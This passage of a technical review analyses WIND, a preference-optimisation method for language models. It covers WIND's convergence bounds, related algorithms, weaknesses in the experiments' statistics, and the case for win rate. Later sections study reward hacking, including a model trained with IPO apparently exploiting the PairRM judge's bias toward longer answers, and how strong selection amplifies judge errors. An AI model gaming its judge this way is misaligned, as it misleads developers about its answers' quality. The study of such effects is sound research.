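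KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_ref)/(1+βη)ᵀ + 2δ/β + sampling error

Here δ is the judge's largest error on any pair of responses to any prompt. The sampling error shrinks roughly as 1/√M, so reaching an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. The total sample count that Yang and colleagues give omits a factor for the number of rounds, about 1/(βη), which is 100 at β = η = 0.1.

The theorem keeps Theorem 3's condition that η is at most β and adds several assumptions. The network must be able to represent each round's target exactly, and its logits must stay bounded and change smoothly with its parameters. Neither the equilibrium nor any intermediate policy may put too much probability on responses that are rare under the reference. Training must find the lowest loss on each round's sample, and the loss must have no flat regions where training could stall before reaching it. Yang and colleagues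 cite proofs of this last property for very large networks, including transformers, the type of network used in language models.

The judge-error term can make the theorem's bound uninformative. The divergence between the equilibrium and the reference policy is at most 1/(2β), because the equilibrium policy wins exactly half the time against itself. If δ is above 1/4, the judge-error term alone exceeds 1/(2β), and the theorem does not guarantee that training brings the policy any closer to the equilibrium. A judge that gives definite verdicts and reverses a single clear preference has δ = 1.

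A developer can avoid this term by taking the judge's preferences as the goal, as long as swapping two answers always reverses the verdict. The theorem then covers convergence to the equilibrium defined by those preferences, but not whether people would agree with the judge.

The sampling error contains a larger problem. It grows with the square root of a constant:

C₁ = C_π × exp[(2/β) × (δ + L₀(1+βη)/η + 1)]

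C_π, which is at least 1, measures how far the policies concentrate on responses that are rare under the reference. L₀ bounds how much a response's logit can differ between any two settings of the network. With β = η = 0.1, L₀ = 1 and a perfect judge, the exponent is 222 and C₁ is at least 10⁹⁶. The required number of samples is proportional to C₁, so the guarantee requires more data than anyone could collect. L₀ = 1 is also far too small for whole responses, whose log-probabilities can easily differ by tens or hundreds. At β = η = 1 the exponential is only about 400, but the penalty is then too strong for WIND to approximate iterative best-of-N.

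C₁ is so large because training measures errors on responses the current policy generates, while convergence depends on the responses the equilibrium favours. If the current policy hardly ever produces those, training can miss large errors on them. The proof assumes the worst case, in which every round's fitting error is as large as possible and always suppresses the same responses. That assumption accounts for 202 of the 222 in the exponent, so the size of C₁ probably reflects a loose proof more than a weakness of the algorithm.

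Theorem 4 still shows that errors do not build up without limit over many rounds, because each round's pull toward the equilibrium shrinks earlier errors. More data reduces the sampling error but does not correct the judge's errors. A developer cannot use the theorem to work out how many responses to collect.

### Later algorithms for preference games

Several later algorithms look for an equilibrium of the game without the penalty. Magnetic Preference Optimization uses the same magnetic mirror descent as WIND but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. Wang and colleagues proved that if each stage reaches an equilibrium, the policies converge to an equilibrium of the unpenalized game. In their safety experiments with Gemma 2B, a small Google model, updating the reference policy worked better than keeping it fixed. They argue that a permanent penalty misrepresents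 human preferences. But removing the penalty also removes a common safeguard against the policy exploiting errors in the judge.

An algorithm based on optimistic online mirror descent, presented at NeurIPS 2025, improved the proven error bound for the unpenalized game from order 1/√T to order 1/T. COMAL, presented at ICLR 2026, solves a series of penalized games, updating the reference between them, and its final policy provably converges to an exact equilibrium of the unpenalized game.

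In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that PairRM, the small judge model used to label SPPO's training data, often rates one answer as near-certain to beat another that means almost the same thing. S-SPPO moves such ratings toward a tie. If the judge gives one answer a 95% chance of winning and the two answers have a similarity of 0.9, the training target becomes 54.5%. A second term in the loss keeps the model's internal representations of the two answers apart. After three rounds of training on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, S-SPPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 44.8% for SPPO.

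WIND could have the same problem, since it also compares two answers from one model. The correction would be easy to add to WIND because the softened win rates of any two responses still add up to 1, and Theorem 3 therefore still holds.

The table compares the main guarantees. For SPPO and S-SPPO, the error is how far the average policy is from being unbeatable, and for the other methods it is a KL divergence.

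| Method | Penalty in the game solved | Policy that converges | Proved error after T rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback | Yes | Final | Order 1/T |
| SPPO | No | Average | Order 1/√T |
| WIND, exact update | Yes | Final | Shrinks by a constant factor each round |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | No | Final | Constant factor per round while the reference is fixed, no overall rate |
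| S-SPPO | No | Average | Order 1/√T |

Neither Wang and colleagues' experiments nor those of Chen and colleagues include WIND as a baseline, although both methods are close relatives of it.

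## The language-model experiments and what a win rate measures

Yang and colleagues tested WIND on one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Training ran for three rounds on 16 Nvidia A100 GPUs. In each round, the current model answered 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000, and PairRM judged the answers.

The baselines were SPPO and a variant of J-BOND that Yang and colleagues do not describe further. They built WIND and both baselines on SPPO's published code and changed only the training objective and the way the model samples answers.

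Schuurmans and his coauthors scored the models on four benchmarks. GSM8K contains school math problems. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible ending to an unfinished passage, and MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers to 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, on a scale of 1 to 10.

The model and the tests are dated. Llama 3 came out in April 2024, and the strongest current models get nearly everything right on GSM8K. The scores are still useful for comparing training methods on a small model, but they are weak evidence of how well those methods would work on the long, multi-step tasks that developers now train for.

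### Scores after three rounds

The table gives the scores after the third round. The first row gives the untrained model's scores, which come from Wu and colleagues because Yang and colleagues do not report them.

| Model | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.89 | 78.73 | 65.59 | not reported |
| SPPO | 74.91 | 80.86 | 65.60 | 7.91 (best round: 8.03) |
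| J-BOND variant | 76.12 | 77.36 | 65.83 | 7.78 |
| WIND | 77.18 | 79.31 | 65.87 | 8.20 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize the trend, writing that WIND kept improving on GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU while SPPO and the J-BOND variant got worse with more rounds. That is wrong for SPPO on HellaSwag, where its score rose every round, from 79.80 to 80.39 to 80.86. The J-BOND variant's final GSM8K score matched its first-round score, and it gained 0.10 points on MMLU, the same gain as WIND. SPPO solved seven fewer GSM8K problems in the third round than in the first.

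Most of the gaps between methods are small too. WIND solved 14 more of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems than the J-BOND variant did. That gap would pass the usual 5% significance test only if there were no more than about 50 problems that just one of the two models solved. Each model missed about 300 problems, so there were probably more than 50. WIND's lead over SPPO is 30 problems, which is more likely to reflect a real difference between the two models.

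The nine MMLU scores, three per method, differ by at most 0.27 points, or about 38 of the 14,042 questions. Sampling error alone is about 0.4 points for each score.

The gaps on HellaSwag are clearer. WIND answered about 156 fewer of the 10,042 questions correctly than SPPO did, and about 196 more than the J-BOND variant. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The J-BOND variant also scored 1.4 points below the untrained model, so it probably lost some ability on this test.

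On MT-Bench, WIND led SPPO's third round by 0.29 points and SPPO's best round by 0.17. Yang and colleagues call the two methods comparable, which is fair because the test has only 80 questions. If the gap between two models' ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across questions, the standard error would be about 0.17, as large as WIND's lead over SPPO's best round.

These calculations account only for chance in which questions a test contains. Training is also random, so a second run of the same method could give different scores. Yang and colleagues report one run per method, without error bars, so even a clear gap between two trained models may not reflect a difference between the methods.

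All nine of the SPPO scores that Yang and colleagues report on GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU match, to two decimal places, the scores that Wu and colleagues had already published. Yang and colleagues write that they reproduced SPPO by following its published settings on different hardware, but a new training run would almost never match nine scores exactly. More likely, they tested the models that Wu and colleagues had released or copied the published scores, so the comparison of WIND with SPPO would be between training runs by two different teams. Wu and colleagues had also chosen SPPO's settings by PairRM win rate on held-out prompts, while Yang and colleagues do not say how they chose WIND's.

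### Missing settings and a missing comparison

GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU mainly show whether preference training has damaged a model's other abilities, and are poor measures of what WIND optimizes. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, three rounds of SPPO raised the same Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 38.8%, while its scores on these three tests changed by at most about two points.

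Yang and colleagues give no AlpacaEval result and did not compare the trained models' answers directly, so the paper reports no win rate for its language models. A direct comparison would have taken little extra work, since PairRM was already available and the models only had to answer some held-out prompts.

They also do not report β, η or which of WIND's three losses they used. Without β, readers cannot tell which game the training was meant to solve, or how close that game's solution is to the one iterative best-of-N would reach.

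The step size η matters because there were only three rounds. Three exact WIND updates can make a response at most e^(3η) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. This limit is 1.35 at η = 0.1 and about 20 at η = 1. At SPPO's setting of η = 1,000, it has no practical effect. If Yang and colleagues kept η no larger than β, as the convergence guarantee requires, and β was 0.1 or below, three exact updates would barely have changed the model. If they used a step size like SPPO's, the guarantee does not apply to their experiment.

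### Where the time goes

Yang and colleagues show the running times in a bar chart but give no figures in the text. They write that WIND "achieves much better sample efficiency during data generation", and the time saved comes mostly from generating fewer answers. With 20,000 prompts per round, WIND generates 40,000 answers, two per prompt, while SPPO generates 100,000, five per prompt. WIND also makes one comparison per prompt where SPPO makes ten, but PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters, so judging takes little compute next to generating text with an 8-billion-parameter model.

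Generating 60% fewer answers shortens the whole run by less than 60%, because updating the model also takes time. If generation took half of SPPO's running time, the run would be about 30% shorter.

The comparison with J-BOND matters more for the claim that WIND speeds up iterative best-of-N distillation. If the J-BOND variant draws three answers per prompt, as the original J-BOND does, WIND generates only a third fewer answers.

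No experiment compares the methods using equal numbers of generated answers. A test could let WIND generate 100,000 answers per round, as SPPO does, and so cover 50,000 prompts, or it could limit SPPO to two answers per prompt. Either test would show whether WIND makes better use of its answers or only generates fewer.

### The case for win rate

Even a direct win rate would have left open whether the preferred answers are better. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only measure of a model that preference data can justify without further assumptions. They start from two conditions:

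- When there is one prompt, one answer and one opposing answer, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the answer.
- When there are many prompts and answers, each must count in proportion to how often it occurs.

Any policy is a mixture of single answers, so under the second condition its score must be an average over individual comparisons. Under the first condition, the quantity averaged must be h(p), where p is the probability of winning a comparison and h is some increasing function. If h(p) = p, the score is the ordinary win rate. Average reward also qualifies if h is the log-odds, but only under the extra assumption that preference probabilities come from differences between the answers' underlying scores.

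Zhang and Ranganath's standard gives an argument for WIND that Yang and colleagues do not make. The log-win-rate game behind iterative best-of-N averages over the opponent's answers before taking the logarithm, so those answers no longer count in proportion to their frequency. Of the two payoffs, only WIND's is a legitimate measure of a policy by that standard.

However, the proof takes the preferences as given. If people prefer flattering or long-winded answers, a model that produces them has a high win rate. Win rate also doesn't measure how much worse the losing answer is, so a policy that loses 1% of comparisons because its answers are dangerous has the same win rate as one that loses 1% because its answers are slightly dull.

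A well-justified objective may also be hard to optimize. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on two preference datasets. They varied the function h, the regularization strength and the judge, which gave 72 settings. The plain win rate gave better results than its logarithm in 11 of 12 matched settings on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but in only 3 of 12 on the OpenAssistant data. In some settings, the trained model lost to the one it started from more than half the time.

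How far training had reduced the loss predicted the final win rate better than the choice of objective did. These results do not transfer directly to WIND, because the experiments' logarithm applies to single comparisons and WIND trains by regression. They still suggest that replacing the log win rate with the win rate will not reliably produce a better model, even though it makes the game easier to analyse.

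### When the judge is wrong

In practice the win rate comes from a judge model, and strong selection favours answers that the judge overrates. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, note that win rate rises with N in theory, but too large an N can make answers worse in practice. Both can be true if the theoretical win rate is based on the same scores used to select the answers.

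Wu and colleagues found what looks like an example with PairRM. Besides SPPO, they trained Mistral 7B with identity preference optimization (IPO), another method that learns from comparisons of the model's own answers. According to PairRM, each round of IPO beat the one before, and the third also beat the third round of SPPO. But over the three rounds, IPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, fell from 23.8% to 21.1% to 20.1%, while its average answer grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward longer answers.

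In the same experiments, PairRM remained useful under moderate optimization pressure. After three rounds of SPPO, using PairRM to pick the best of 16 answers still raised the Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 32.1%. Yang and colleagues do not report the length of WIND's answers, so it is unclear whether WIND behaved more like SPPO or IPO. The MT-Bench result does not resolve this, because GPT-4 can also favour long answers.

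Sessa and colleagues conjectured that BOND resists reward hacking because it uses ranks and the logarithm. Ranks limit the effect of an absurdly high score from a reward model, because the answer that gets it counts only as the best of the set, but they don't stop a flawed answer from ranking first.

WIND bases its reward on an answer's rank, as BOND does, but without taking the logarithm. Against a fixed set of opponents, moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 2nd adds 0.69 to BOND's reward and only 0.01 to the win rate, so WIND penalizes very bad answers less. Moving from the 98th percentile to the 99th adds about 0.01 under either reward. Answers that exploit the judge rank near the top, where the logarithm makes almost no difference, so dropping it should only slightly weaken protection against them.

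### How much selection a judge can support

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, worked out how far selection can go before the reward model's errors dominate. They measure a reward model's error, ε, by how often it picks the wrong one of two answers drawn from the reference policy. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so it can magnify this error by at most a factor of N. The true win rate over the reference policy is therefore at least the win rate measured by the reward model, minus Nε.

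Suppose the reward model is wrong on 1% of pairs. Best-of-8 has a win rate of 0.889 by the reward model's ranking, and its true win rate must be at least 0.81. For best-of-64, the win rate by the reward model's ranking rises to 0.985, but the lower bound on the true win rate falls to 0.34. That is below 0.5, so the bound no longer guarantees that selection helps.

A small N has its own cost, because good answers may not turn up among so few samples. Sriraman and Block compare best-of-N with any better policy one might hope to match. Up to a constant, the shortfall in win rate is at most:

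N · ε · ln(1/ε) + excess(N / ln(1/ε))

Here excess(M) is the part of the better policy's probability that exceeds M times the reference policy's. The first term grows with N and the second shrinks, so the best N balances them. Sriraman and Block also proved that any method that draws answers from the reference policy and scores them with the same reward model falls short by nearly as much in some cases. Well-tuned best-of-N is therefore optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

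The result is a response to a 2025 paper by Audrey Huang and coauthors, which showed that best-of-N is not optimal for average reward, even with a well-chosen N. Their proof relies on rare answers whose true reward differs greatly from the estimate. Such answers can change the average a lot but hardly affect the win rate. When every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and Huang and coauthors had already found tuned best-of-N optimal in that case. Sriraman and Block prefer win rate because developers train and test reward models on comparisons, but average reward is the better measure if rare failures are very harmful.

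The guarantee is weak for judges with realistic error rates. Zhang and Ranganath's reward models agreed on 81% to 83% of pairs with the judge that had labelled their training data. If a judge had the corresponding error rate of 17% to 19% on a model's own answers, Nε would exceed 1 by N = 6. The bound assumes the worst case, in which selection favours exactly the answers the judge gets wrong, so larger values of N may still work well.

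Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that picks at random from the top 1/M of the sampled answers. The variant makes no answer much more than M times as likely as it was under the original model, however many samples it draws, so extra samples do not increase reward hacking.

In WIND, β controls how strongly the policy favours top-ranked answers, as N does in best-of-N. If the judge ranks answers strictly and repeats are rare, the equilibrium makes the top-ranked answer β(e^(1/β) − 1) times as likely as the reference policy does. That factor is 3.2 at β = 0.5 and about 2,200 at β = 0.1, where WIND's equilibrium favours the top answer about as strongly as best-of-2,200 would. At β = 0, only the judge's highest-ranked answers remain, and these may not be good.

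The judge's mistakes therefore do the most damage when β is small, which is also when WIND is close to iterative best-of-N. Stopping after a few rounds limits the damage, as choosing a moderate N does for best-of-N. A developer can't use PairRM's judgments to decide when to stop, because by that measure IPO was still improving in its third round. The developer would need people, or a judge not used in training, to compare the answers from each round.
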